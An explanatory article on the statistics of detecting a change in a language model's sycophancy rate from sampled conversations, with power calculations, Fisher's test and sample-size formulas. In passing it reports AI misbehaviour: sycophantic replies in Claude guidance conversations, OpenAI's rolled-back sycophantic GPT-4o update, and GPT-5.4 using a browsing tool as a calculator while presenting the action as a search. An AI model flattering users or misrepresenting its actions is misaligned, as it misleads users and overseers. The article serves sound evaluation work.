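# How many sampled conversations it takes to detect a change in a language model's behavior rate

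## Behavior rates and the conversations that sample them

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold conversations. Developers update these assistants several times a year, and each update can change how the assistant behaves. One change developers watch for is a rise in sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them where a frank reply would disagree. An assistant is sycophantic in only some of its conversations, and an update may raise or lower that fraction.

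Before a company releases an update, its staff usually talk to the new version to judge how it behaves. A few dozen conversations are a tiny sample of those users will have, so chance affects their judgment. Suppose the old version gives sycophantic replies in 5 percent of conversations and the new version in 10 percent. In a service with a million conversations a day, the update adds 50,000 sycophantic ones daily. A tester who holds forty conversations should expect about four sycophantic ones with the new version and about two with the old, a difference easily attributed to chance.

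### Why the same prompt gives different replies

An assistant writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual rule:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favors high scores. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2, the lower-scoring one is drawn about 12 percent of the time at T = 1 and under 2 percent at T = 0.5. Each draw also affects the tokens that come after it. A reply that opens with "You're right" will probably go on to agree, so one draw near the start can determine whether the tester sees sycophancy.

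At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, but replies to the same prompt often still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies varied because the server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. When Thinking Machines used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical,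 but someone testing through a commercial service can't control the order.

Eighty wordings of a biography still count as one behavior, but with refusals, chance also changes the behavior itself. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) covers repeated runs of harmful prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The mean flip rate was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.0, and judging each prompt by a single reply misclassified 7.6 percent of them. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature and found failure rates of about 5.5 percent at 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. Broadwater's figures are weaker evidence that chance changes the behavior, because they pool the prompts, and a pooled 5.5 percent could come from a few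 prompts that fail every time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to reduce noise, because the model may have a different behavior rate at that temperature. For example, if a prompt calls for a one-token answer, agree or disagree, and the model wrongly agrees 10 percent of the time at the product's usual temperature, it will never wrongly agree at temperature 0, so the test would miss the behavior. In one of Miller's worked examples, changing only the temperature moves the average score on a true/false test from 2/3 to 3/4.

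Chance also enters through the choice of prompts. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and writes the score on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average score that the question would get over many replies and εᵢ is the luck of the one reply. For a person typing prompts by hand the random-draw assumption is a stretch, since people type what comes to mind. But without something like it, forty conversations carry no information about the conversations nobody held, and all the calculations below rely on it.

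### Counting yes and no

The behavior rate is the probability that a conversation drawn from a stated set of prompts shows a stated behavior. A tester has to fix both the prompts and the behavior, because changing either can change the rate. The baseline rate is the old model's behavior rate, which the tester compares with the new model's. The deployment rate is the behavior rate over real users' conversations with the model.

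To estimate any of these, someone decides for each conversation whether it shows the behavior, yes or no. Statisticians call a yes/no event with a fixed probability p of "yes" a Bernoulli trial, and Broadwater models every reply as one. For a conversation on a randomly drawn prompt, p is the average of the individual prompts' chances. How the chances are spread does not matter here, which may seem odd. One model might respond sycophantically to every prompt 5 percent of the time; another might do so every time on one prompt in twenty and never on the rest. As long as the tester draws a fresh prompt for each conversation, both models produce counts with exactly the same distribution. (That stops being true once the tester repeats prompts.)

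If the tester holds n independent conversations, the number X that show the behavior follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence containing k yeses and n − k noes, and the fraction in front counts how many such sequences there are. The mean of X is np. Its standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from the mean, is √(np(1 − p)). For forty conversations at a rate of 5 percent the mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 1.4; at 10 percent they are 4 and about 1.9. The full distributions look like this:

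| Sycophantic conversations out of 40 | Probability if the rate is 5% | Probability if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 20.6% |

The columns overlap a great deal. A model with the doubled rate still produces two or fewer sycophantic conversations in about 22 percent of samples, and a model with the old rate produces four or more in about 14 percent. A count of three is nearly as likely under one rate as the other, so it tells a tester almost nothing about which model produced the sample.

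Larger samples make the two models easier to distinguish, because the gap between the mean counts grows in proportion to n while the standard deviations grow only with its square root. At 4,000 conversations, the means are 200 and 400 and the standard deviations are about 14 and 19, so the two distributions barely overlap.

The formula applies only to independent conversations, and hands-on testing tends to break that condition. A tester who gets one odd reply will naturally try ten similar prompts. This is a sensible way to understand a failure, but the ten conversations aren't independent samples, because the tester chose their theme in response to the first. A rate computed from them can be far from the true rate.

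### False alarms, misses and intervals

Suppose the tester knows that the old model's rate is 5 percent, and decides in advance to report a rise if five or more of forty conversations with the new model are sycophantic. If the new model's rate is also 5 percent, 4.8 percent of samples will still contain five or more sycophantic conversations. Reporting a rise in that case is a false alarm, a conclusion that the rate changed when it did not. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm that the tester is willing to allow, and by custom it is 5 percent.

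Now suppose the rate has risen from 5 to 10 percent. The tester will still see four or fewer sycophantic conversations about 63 percent of the time, and so will not report a change. Failing to detect a real change is called a miss. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size, or one minus the probability of a miss, so this rule has about 37 percent power against a rise from 5 to 10 percent. The customary target is 80 percent. Power depends on the size of the change, and the same rule would detect a rise to 30 percent almost every time. In Miller and in textbooks, false alarms and misses are called Type I and Type II errors.

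The tester could lower the threshold for reporting a rise to four sycophantic conversations. This raises power to about 58 percent, but it also raises the false alarm rate to about 14 percent, and a team that gets a false alarm on one harmless update in seven will soon ignore the alarms. With a fixed number of conversations, the tester can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Even the 37 percent power is optimistic, because testers seldom know the baseline rate exactly. They have to estimate it from another sample, which adds noise, and a two-sided test, which also checks for a fall in the rate, needs a higher threshold for reporting a rise.

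Testers often want an estimate of the rate instead of a verdict. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that covers the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 percent. That percentage is not the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true rate. The standard error estimates how much the observed rate would vary from one sample to the next. For yes/no data, Miller gives the standard error as √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the observed rate and n is the sample size, and the 95 percent interval as s̄ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

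With two sycophantic conversations out of forty, s̄ is 5 percent and the formula gives a range from about −1.8 to 11.8 percent, although a rate cannot be negative. The formula relies on an approximation that works well for large counts but badly for a count of two, and for a count of zero it gives a range of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives about 1.4 to 16.5 percent for the same data. Both ranges contain 5 and 10 percent, so a tester who observes exactly the old rate in forty conversations cannot rule out that the rate has doubled.

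### How large real rates are

Rates of 5 and 10 percent are realistic for sycophancy, at least on some subjects. Anthropic, which develops Claude, measured sycophancy in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another automatic grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. By this measure, 9 percent of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behavior. The share was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. It was also higher when users pushed back against Claude, at 18 percent compared with 9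 percent when they did not.

With so many conversations, the sampling error on the overall figure is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. Grading mistakes are the larger worry, and Anthropic acknowledges that its graders may miscategorize conversations.

Because sycophancy rates differ between topics, a tester comparing two models can mistake a different mix of prompts for a change in behavior. Relationship questions made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so at a rate of 25 percent they contribute 3 of the overall 9 percentage points, and the rate for all other topics is about 7 percent. A tester who drew half of the prompts from relationships would measure about 16 percent with no change in the model. That increase is larger than the one from 5 to 10 percent. The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Guidance conversations were only about 6 percent of the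 filtered sample, so sycophantic guidance made up roughly half a percent of the whole sample, and a tester who chatted about code and recipes might never see any.

Other behaviors are far rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, estimates that about 0.056 percent of conversation turns would be potential violations of the company's policy on harassment. That is about one reply in 1,800, so a tester who reads forty replies has roughly a 2 percent chance of seeing one. The estimate is for the model without its other safeguards, and OpenAI calls the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. On a separate set of prompts chosen for their difficulty, the same model failed on harassment about 18 percent of the time, roughly 320 times as often. The two rates are compatible because they cover different sets of prompts.

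One way to estimate a new model's behavior rates is to replay real conversations with it in place of the old model and grade its replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this approach, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates per 100,000 turns. In 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, for instance, GPT-5.4 used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

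### Hands-on testing and the GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of hands-on testing in a release decision is older than these measurements. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts (offline evaluations) and ran safety evaluations aimed mostly at malicious use. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users (an A/B test). Finally, internal experts spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check".

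The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions and released the new version. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since said that the release was the wrong decision.

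*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) attributes the decision to researchers' and engineers' habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. That seems fair, but the numbers they trusted didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it. The A/B test recorded, among other things, whether users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI says user feedback can favor more agreeable replies. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have measured the sycophancy rate.

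The testers were right about this update, but the episode does not prove that a few expert conversations can reliably catch what large tests overlook. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 but did not publish how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so the false-alarm rate of their impressions is unknown. It also did not publish how many conversations the testers held, or the share of sycophantic replies before and after the update. The power of the hands-on testing depends on these last three numbers, so without them nobody can calculate whether the testers had a good chance of noticing the change or were lucky to notice it.

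## What 20, 50 or 100 conversations can show

Suppose a tester has one afternoon to check the update that raises sycophancy from 5 to 10 percent, and holds 20 conversations with the old model and 20 with the new one. The old model gets through all 20 without being sycophantic with probability 0.95²⁰, which is 36 percent. For the new model the figure is 0.90²⁰, or 12 percent. The probability that the old model is sycophantic exactly once is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent, and the binomial formula gives the rest in the same way:

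| Sycophantic conversations out of 20 | Old model (5%) | New model (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 19.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 13.3% |

The tester sees one count from each column. To find how often the new model's count is higher, we can multiply the probability of each possible old count by the probability that the new count exceeds it, then add the results. An old count of 0 contributes 0.358 × 0.878, or 31.5 percentage points. An old count of 1 contributes 23.0 points, an old count of 2 contributes 6.1, and higher old counts together contribute less than 1. The new model's count is therefore higher in 61 percent of comparisons. The counts are equal in another 21 percent, and the new model's count is lower in 17 percent, which makes an update that doubled the sycophancy rate look like an improvement.

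More conversations help, though slowly. The chance that the new model shows no more sycophancy than the old one falls from 39 percent at 20 conversations per model to 22 percent at 50 and 11 percent at 100. That makes 100 conversations sound nearly sufficient, until one asks how often the new model would come out ahead if the update had changed nothing:

| Conversations per model | New model has the higher count, if its rate doubled to 10% | New model has the higher count, if its rate is still 5% |
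|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 34% |
| 50 | 78% | 41% |
| 100 | 89% | 43% |

Two models with the same behavior rate seldom produce equal counts, and ties become rarer as the sample grows. When the counts differ, the new model has the higher one half of the time. A tester who flagged every update with a higher count would therefore flag about two in five of those that left the rate unchanged. The tester needs a rule for how much higher the count must be before flagging an update.

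### Fisher's exact test

The standard test for small counts is Fisher's exact test. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an AI agent has got worse since its last version, uses either this test or the z-test described below.

The test works like a card game. Say the tester found no sycophantic conversations with the old model and five with the new one. Write each of the 40 conversations on a card, mark the five sycophantic ones, shuffle, and deal 20 cards to each model. If the update changed nothing, the real result is just such a deal, because a sycophantic conversation was as likely to come from one model as from the other. The probability that all five marked cards go to the new model is

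20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 = 0.0236

Each fraction is the chance that the next marked card also lands in the new model's pile, given that the previous ones did. In general, if the two samples contain t sycophantic conversations between them and n per model, the probability that the new model gets exactly a of them is

P(a) = C(n, a) · C(n, t − a) / C(2n, t)

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a things out of n.

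A two-sided test also has to count deals that are just as lopsided in the other direction. All five cards going to the old model has the same probability, so the total is 4.7 percent. This total is the p-value: the probability, if the rates are equal, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Since 4.7 percent is below the 5 percent significance level, the tester may report a change. Other results with 20 conversations per model come out as follows:

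| Old model | New model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.044 |

In the first row, the old model has one sycophantic conversation and the new one has two, which is what the true rates would produce on average. The p-value is 1, the highest possible. If the old model has no sycophantic conversations, the new one must be sycophantic in at least a quarter of its conversations for the difference to be significant. If the old model has one, the new one must have at least seven.

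Under the binomial distribution, the old model shows no sycophancy in 35.8 percent of samples and the new one shows five or more cases in 4.3 percent, so both happen in 1.5 percent of comparisons. Adding the rarer combinations, such as 1 against 7, brings the power to about 1.6 percent. A tester who compared sixty updates this way, each of which doubled the sycophancy rate, should expect to detect one.

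A non-significant result then gives a team almost no reason to believe that the rate has not doubled, because it occurs in 98.4 percent of comparisons if the rate has doubled and in 99.8 percent if it has not.

The test itself causes some of this weakness. With counts this small, the p-value drops from 0.11 when four conversations show the behavior to 0.047 when five do, so the test needs five to get below 0.05. When both rates are 5 percent, it gives a false alarm only about 0.2 percent of the time, although the tester was willing to accept 5 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language model tests, accept that Fisher's test keeps the false alarm rate within the chosen limit at any sample size, but call it overly conservative, especially when samples are small.

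They recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the counts. Their prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. If the old model produces one sycophantic conversation and the new model two, the probability that the new model's rate is higher is about 70 percent. If the old model produces none and the new model four, the probability is 97.6 percent and the 95 percent interval for the difference just excludes zero, so the tester can report a change with one fewer sycophantic conversation than Fisher's test requires.

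That 70 percent is more useful to a tester than a p-value of 1.00, but the calculation behind it gives no weight to the possibility that the update left the rate exactly unchanged. Its prior also treats sycophancy rates of 90 percent and 5 percent as equally likely, which is implausible to anyone who has used these assistants. Reporting a change whenever the interval excludes zero raises the power only slightly, from 1.6 percent to about 5 percent.

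A one-sided test helps even less. *AgentAssay* tests only for declines in performance, which here amounts to halving the p-value. For none against four, that gives 5.3 percent, still just above the 5 percent threshold, and the power rises only to 2 percent because 40 conversations contain too little information.

### Power from 20 to 435 conversations

For larger samples, testers usually replace the card game with a z-test. It divides the observed difference between the two rates by its standard error and reports a change if the answer is more than 1.96 in either direction. When the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

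SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With rates of 5 and 10 percent and 20 conversations per model, this is 8.3 percentage points. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 × 8.3, or about 16 points, before the tester may report a change, while the true difference is 5. If the observed differences follow a bell curve centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 8.3, about 9 percent of them pass the 16-point mark. That is the approximate power. The table sets it beside the power of Fisher's test for the same rise:

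| Conversations per model | z-test, approximate power | Fisher's exact test, power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 16% | 6% |
| 100 | 27% | 19% |
| 200 | 48% | about 40% |
| 435 | 80% | about 76% |

With 100 conversations per model, the test misses a doubling of the sycophancy rate about three times in four. Detecting it 80 percent of the time, the usual standard, takes about 435 conversations per model, or 870 in total.

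The two columns differ most at the top because the approximation treats the difference between the models as continuous, while with 20 conversations it can only change in steps of 5 points. A difference of exactly 16 points is impossible, so the tester needs to see at least 20, and Fisher's test requires 25. The bell curve also poorly approximates a count that is usually 0, 1 or 2 and cannot be negative. When calculated from binomial counts instead of a bell curve, the z-test's power at 20 conversations is about 5 percent, so the formula overstates the power even of its own test. At 435 conversations, each step is less than a quarter of a point and the mismatch hardly matters.

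Bowyer and colleagues found that the same bell-curve approximation also fails for confidence intervals. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates and checked how often the intervals contained them. For two models compared on small independent samples, the intervals fell well short of their stated coverage. For a single model, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 questions. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so the 92.5 percent figure does not carry over directly to a behavior as uncommon as sycophancy.

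In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend calculating power by simulation. The tester assumes a pair of true rates, has a computer draw thousands of fake samples of the planned size, and runs the intended test on each. The power is the share of samples that give a significant result in the right direction. A tester who is unsure of the true rates can repeat this for several pairs, and the method also works for tests with no convenient power formula.

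Card and colleagues also collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference to see how large such comparisons usually are. In each, people had rated the output of a new system against that of the best older one. The raters saw 100 items or fewer in 69 percent of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18 percent, although researchers have more reason to collect data for a published experiment than for a quick test. The raters also gave scores on a scale, which preserve more information than a yes or no. Even so, when Card and colleagues simulated the most common design, 100 items with three raters each, it had inadequate power unless the two systems differed by at least a fifth of the whole scale. That result is for the more typical amount of variation between raters and items.

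### Testing only the new model

Many testers sample conversations only from the new model. They treat the old model's sycophancy rate as known, because they have used that model for months or the company has measured it on a large sample. This removes the noise that a second sample would add.

With 20 conversations and a baseline rate of exactly 5 percent, three or more sycophantic conversations would turn up 7.5 percent of the time with no change in the rate, and four or more would turn up 1.6 percent of the time. The alarm threshold therefore has to be four. If the model's rate is 10 percent, a sample reaches that threshold 13 percent of the time, so the power is 13 percent. This test uses half as many conversations as Fisher's test on two samples of 20 and has eight times the power. With 50 conversations the threshold is seven and the power is 23 percent. With 100 the threshold is eleven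 and the power is 42 percent.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same calculation to study how often automatic judges, models that grade other models' replies for safety, flip their verdicts. If a judge's verdict flips by chance on 5 percent of items, about 185 items give 80 percent power to detect a flip rate of 10 percent. A tester who knows the baseline would therefore need about 185 conversations instead of 870.

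The saving depends on the baseline being right for the tester's own prompts, and a company-wide figure may not be, since sycophancy varies with the topic. Suppose the old model would have been sycophantic in 8 percent of this tester's conversations, not 5, and the update changed nothing. The false-alarm rate then rises from 1.6 to 7 percent at 20 conversations, and from about 1 percent to 18 percent at 100. In each false alarm, the tester blames the update for a difference that comes from the prompts. Unlike sampling noise, this error grows with the sample, because a larger sample is better at detecting that the rate is not 5 percent. Running the old model on the same kind of prompts takes more conversations and reduces power, but it protects against this mistake.

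### Why a significant result exaggerates the change

Low power also matters when a test does find a difference. If the tester found five sycophantic conversations against none, the small sample would not make that result more impressive.

The tester would report observed rates of 0 and 25 percent, a rise of 25 points, when the true rise is 5 points. No smaller difference is significant with 20 conversations per model, so every significant rise overstates the true one at least fivefold. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* defines the critical effect size as the smallest effect that can reach significance with a given sample and test, which here is 25 points. The paper recommends calculating it when planning a study, to check whether effects of that size are plausible.

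Larger samples reduce this exaggeration but don't eliminate it. At 100 conversations per model, where Fisher's test has 19 percent power, the significant rises average about 10 points, twice the true rise. The average across all samples, significant or not, would be 5 points, so the estimates are unbiased as a whole. Keeping only the significant results inflates the average because most of them come from samples in which chance pushed the difference up.

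Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. For estimates that follow a bell curve, the ratio depends only on power. At 80 percent power it is 1.12, which is harmless, but below about 50 percent it becomes a serious problem. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated clinical trials that compared two averages and found ratios of 1.13 at 80 percent power, 2.12 at 20 percent and 2.86 at 10 percent. An earlier simulation in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gave about 1.4 at 46 percent power and 1.8 at 22 percent. The doubling at 100 conversations agrees well with both simulations, although trials of blood pressure drugs are very different from counts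 of sycophantic replies.

Gelman and Carlin also warn that a significant result can show a change in the wrong direction, and that this becomes a real risk when power falls below about 10 percent. If sycophancy has doubled and we sample 20 conversations per model, roughly one significant result in fifty would show it falling. This risk seems minor compared with the fivefold exaggeration.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's approach, accepts that the inflation happens but argues that the exaggeration ratio does little to help people design studies or interpret results. It recommends the critical effect size or an estimate corrected for the bias instead. This seems right for a tester, because computing the exaggeration ratio requires a guess at the true change, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Computing the critical effect size requires only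 the sample size and the test.

An overestimate from a small sample can make an ineffective fix look successful. Suppose the true rate of sycophancy is 10 percent, but a team sees it in 25 percent of its 20 conversations. The team retrains the model without changing its behavior, then measures again. The second estimate will probably be near 10 percent, and the team will conclude that retraining removed more than half of the problem, when the first estimate was just high by chance. The team can avoid this mistake by treating the first result as a reason to collect a fresh sample and estimating the rate from that sample alone.

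### When a small check is enough

This may seem too pessimistic to anyone who has noticed a difference within ten minutes of trying a new model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical users. It found that 82 percent had informally tried out models on their own prompts, and 86 percent said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested.

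They need not be fooling themselves. Everything above concerns a rise of 5 percentage points, and power climbs steeply with the size of the change. With 20 conversations per model and an old rate of 5 percent, Fisher's test has the following power:

| New model's rate | Power with 20 conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 89% |

For a jump from 5 to 50 percent, 15 conversations per model give 74 percent power, so reaching the usual 80 percent takes between 15 and 20. A tester who knows the baseline rate is 5 percent needs fewer. Three sycophantic conversations out of ten are enough for an alarm, because a model with a 5 percent rate would produce at least three only about 1 percent of the time, while a model with a 50 percent rate would do so 95 percent of the time.

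Changes that large do occur, because many of the qualities people notice are present in nearly every reply. If an update makes the assistant wordier, warmer or more likely to use bullet points, the behavior rate may go from near 0% to near 100%, and a handful of conversations will show it. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, the criteria respondents used most often were correctness, clarity and fit with their own way of working, and at least the last two can be judged from any reply. This may also be why some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

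The survey cannot show how often these impressions were correct. The respondents volunteered through social media, and a person who tries many models will sometimes get an unusual run of replies and remember it. Small checks also quickly become less likely to detect a change as it gets smaller. A rise from 5 to 20 percent, which users would surely complain about, goes undetected five times in six with 20 conversations per model and about half the time with 50.

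A small sample can rule out a very high rate of sycophancy. If two of 20 conversations with the new model are sycophantic, the tester can dismiss the idea that half of its conversations are, since a model with that rate would produce two or fewer in only about one sample in 5,000. But the result can't reliably distinguish a rate of 10 percent from the old rate of 5 percent. Two is the most likely count at 10 percent, and it would also occur about one time in five at 5 percent. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) warns that tests with few questions will probably miss small differences. A tester who wants to find one has to decide how small a difference matters before deciding how many conversations to hold.

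## Calculating the number of conversations needed

A tester who wants a specific chance of detecting a change has to choose four numbers before holding any conversations. In the running example, these are a baseline rate of 5 percent, a smallest change worth detecting of 5 percentage points, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. The tester then uses a formula to calculate the sample size from these numbers.

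Statisticians call calculating the sample size in advance a prospective power analysis. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, describes it as a routine part of planning clinical trials that would also help in deciding how large a test set to build. The toolkit also offers a retrospective analysis, which calculates power after the experiment and can mislead. If someone treats the observed difference as the true one, a result that only just reaches significance will always appear to have about 50 percent power, so the calculation adds nothing to the p-value.

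### The two-proportion formula

Each test samples n fresh conversations per model and subtracts the old model's observed rate from the new model's. If the test were repeated many times, these differences would form a bell curve, centered on zero if the update changed nothing and on 5 percentage points if it raised the rate from 5 to 10 percent. With 20 conversations per model, the curves for these two cases overlap heavily. Both curves narrow as n grows, and the tester needs n to be large enough for a single cut-off to separate them.

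To keep false alarms at 5 percent, split evenly between rises and falls, the cut-off for a rise has to lie 1.96 standard errors above zero, because 2.5 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. To give 80 percent power, it has to lie 0.842 standard errors below the true change, because 80 percent of the curve lies above that point. The smallest sample that meets both conditions is the one for which

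δ = 1.96 · S₀ + 0.842 · S₁

where δ is the true change, S₀ is the standard error of the difference if the rates are equal, and S₁ is the standard error if they are not. For S₀ we use the average of the two rates, p̄, which is 7.5 percent here, so S₀ = √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). S₁ is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), as before. Substituting these and solving for n gives

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

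With rates of 5 and 10 percent, the numerator is (1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708)², or 1.086, and the denominator is 0.0025. Dividing gives 434.4, which rounds up to 435 conversations per model. At that sample size the cut-off is 3.5 percentage points, so the new model has to produce about 15 more sycophantic conversations than the old one before the tester reports a rise.

Miller derives a formula for scores of any kind in the same way. It uses the same standard error on both sides of the cut-off. For yes/no results from two independent samples it gives 432, which is too close to the earlier figure for the difference to matter.

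The version with p̄ also reproduces a published example from SAS, which makes statistical software. In the example, 31 percent of a school district's students pass an algebra exam, and a company claims its teaching program will raise that to 33 percent. Testing the claim with 80 percent power takes 6,726 students in each group, even with a one-sided test. With 2,000 in each group, the power is only 39 percent.

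### Choosing the baseline and the change

The best source for the baseline is an earlier measurement of the old model, on the same kind of prompts and with the same definition of the behavior. Without one, the tester can run a pilot, but a small pilot leaves a lot of room. Five sycophantic conversations out of 100 are compatible with any rate from about 2 to 11 percent. It is therefore worth running the formula for several baselines:

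| Baseline rate | Conversations per model to detect a rise of 5 points | Conversations per model to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 326 | 749 |
| 5% | 435 | 435 |
| 8% | 589 | 258 |

As the baseline rises, the number of conversations needed increases in the column for a fixed rise and decreases in the column for a doubling. A higher baseline makes the counts noisier, but it also makes a doubling a larger change in points. If a tester is unsure of the baseline, the cautious guess is therefore a high one when the change of interest is a number of points and a low one when it is a ratio.

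The smallest change worth detecting depends on what the team would do about it. In a service with a million daily conversations, a rise in the sycophancy rate from 5 to 6 percent adds 10,000 sycophantic conversations a day, and detecting it takes 8,158 conversations per model. A test this large is useful only if the team would hold back the update over such a rise, as it might if the model were agreeing with users who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

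The calculation should use the smallest change that would affect a decision, which may differ from the change one expects to find. SAS uses the 2-point increase in the pass rate that the company claims, which requires 6,726 students per group. But the program is expensive, and the administrators might only want it if it raised the pass rate by at least 5 points. Planning for that change takes 1,101 students per group.

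If the budget fixes the number of conversations, the tester can solve the formula for the size of the change instead, which Miller calls the minimum detectable effect. From a baseline of 5 percent, 100 conversations per model give 80 percent power only if the new rate is at least about 17 percent. With 200 conversations per model, the new rate must be at least 13 percent, and with 1,000, about 8 percent. If the tester cares about much smaller increases, the planned test is probably not worth running.

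Miller gives the example of a 3-point difference between two models that answer the same questions. Under Miller's assumptions about how the scores vary, detecting this difference takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000. Miller's figure of 969 is close to the 1,059 conversations per model needed to detect a rise in sycophancy from 5 to 8 percent, but this is partly a coincidence, because Miller's scores are fractions and the two models' scores are correlated.

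Power of 80 percent applies only to the size of change the tester planned for. With 435 conversations per model, the test would detect a rise from 5 to 15 percent almost every time, but a rise to 7.5 percent only about a third of the time. If the test finds no change, the tester has fairly good evidence against a doubling to 10 percent but little evidence against a rise to 7.5 percent. Card and colleagues point out that every power analysis rests on assumptions, and that there is unlikely to be a single correct one.

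### Power, one-sided tests and known baselines

The tester can also change the error rates or the test itself. All of these figures are for a rise from 5 to 10 percent:

| Design | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Two-sided, 5% false alarms, 80% power | 435 per model |
| The same with a continuity correction | 474 per model |
| The same with 90% power | 582 per model |
| The same with 1% false alarms | 647 per model |
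| The same but one-sided | 343 per model |
| The same with an exactly known baseline | 185, new model only |

The continuity correction adjusts for using a smooth bell curve to approximate counts, which are whole numbers. It adds about 2/δ conversations per model, which is 40 for a change of 0.05. A tester planning to use Fisher's exact test should use the corrected figure, because that test has only about 76 percent power at 435 conversations per model.

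Raising the power from 80 to 90 percent takes a third more conversations and halves the probability of missing a real change. This seems worthwhile for a release decision, because a miss would send the sycophantic version to users, while a false alarm would take only the time needed to rerun the test.

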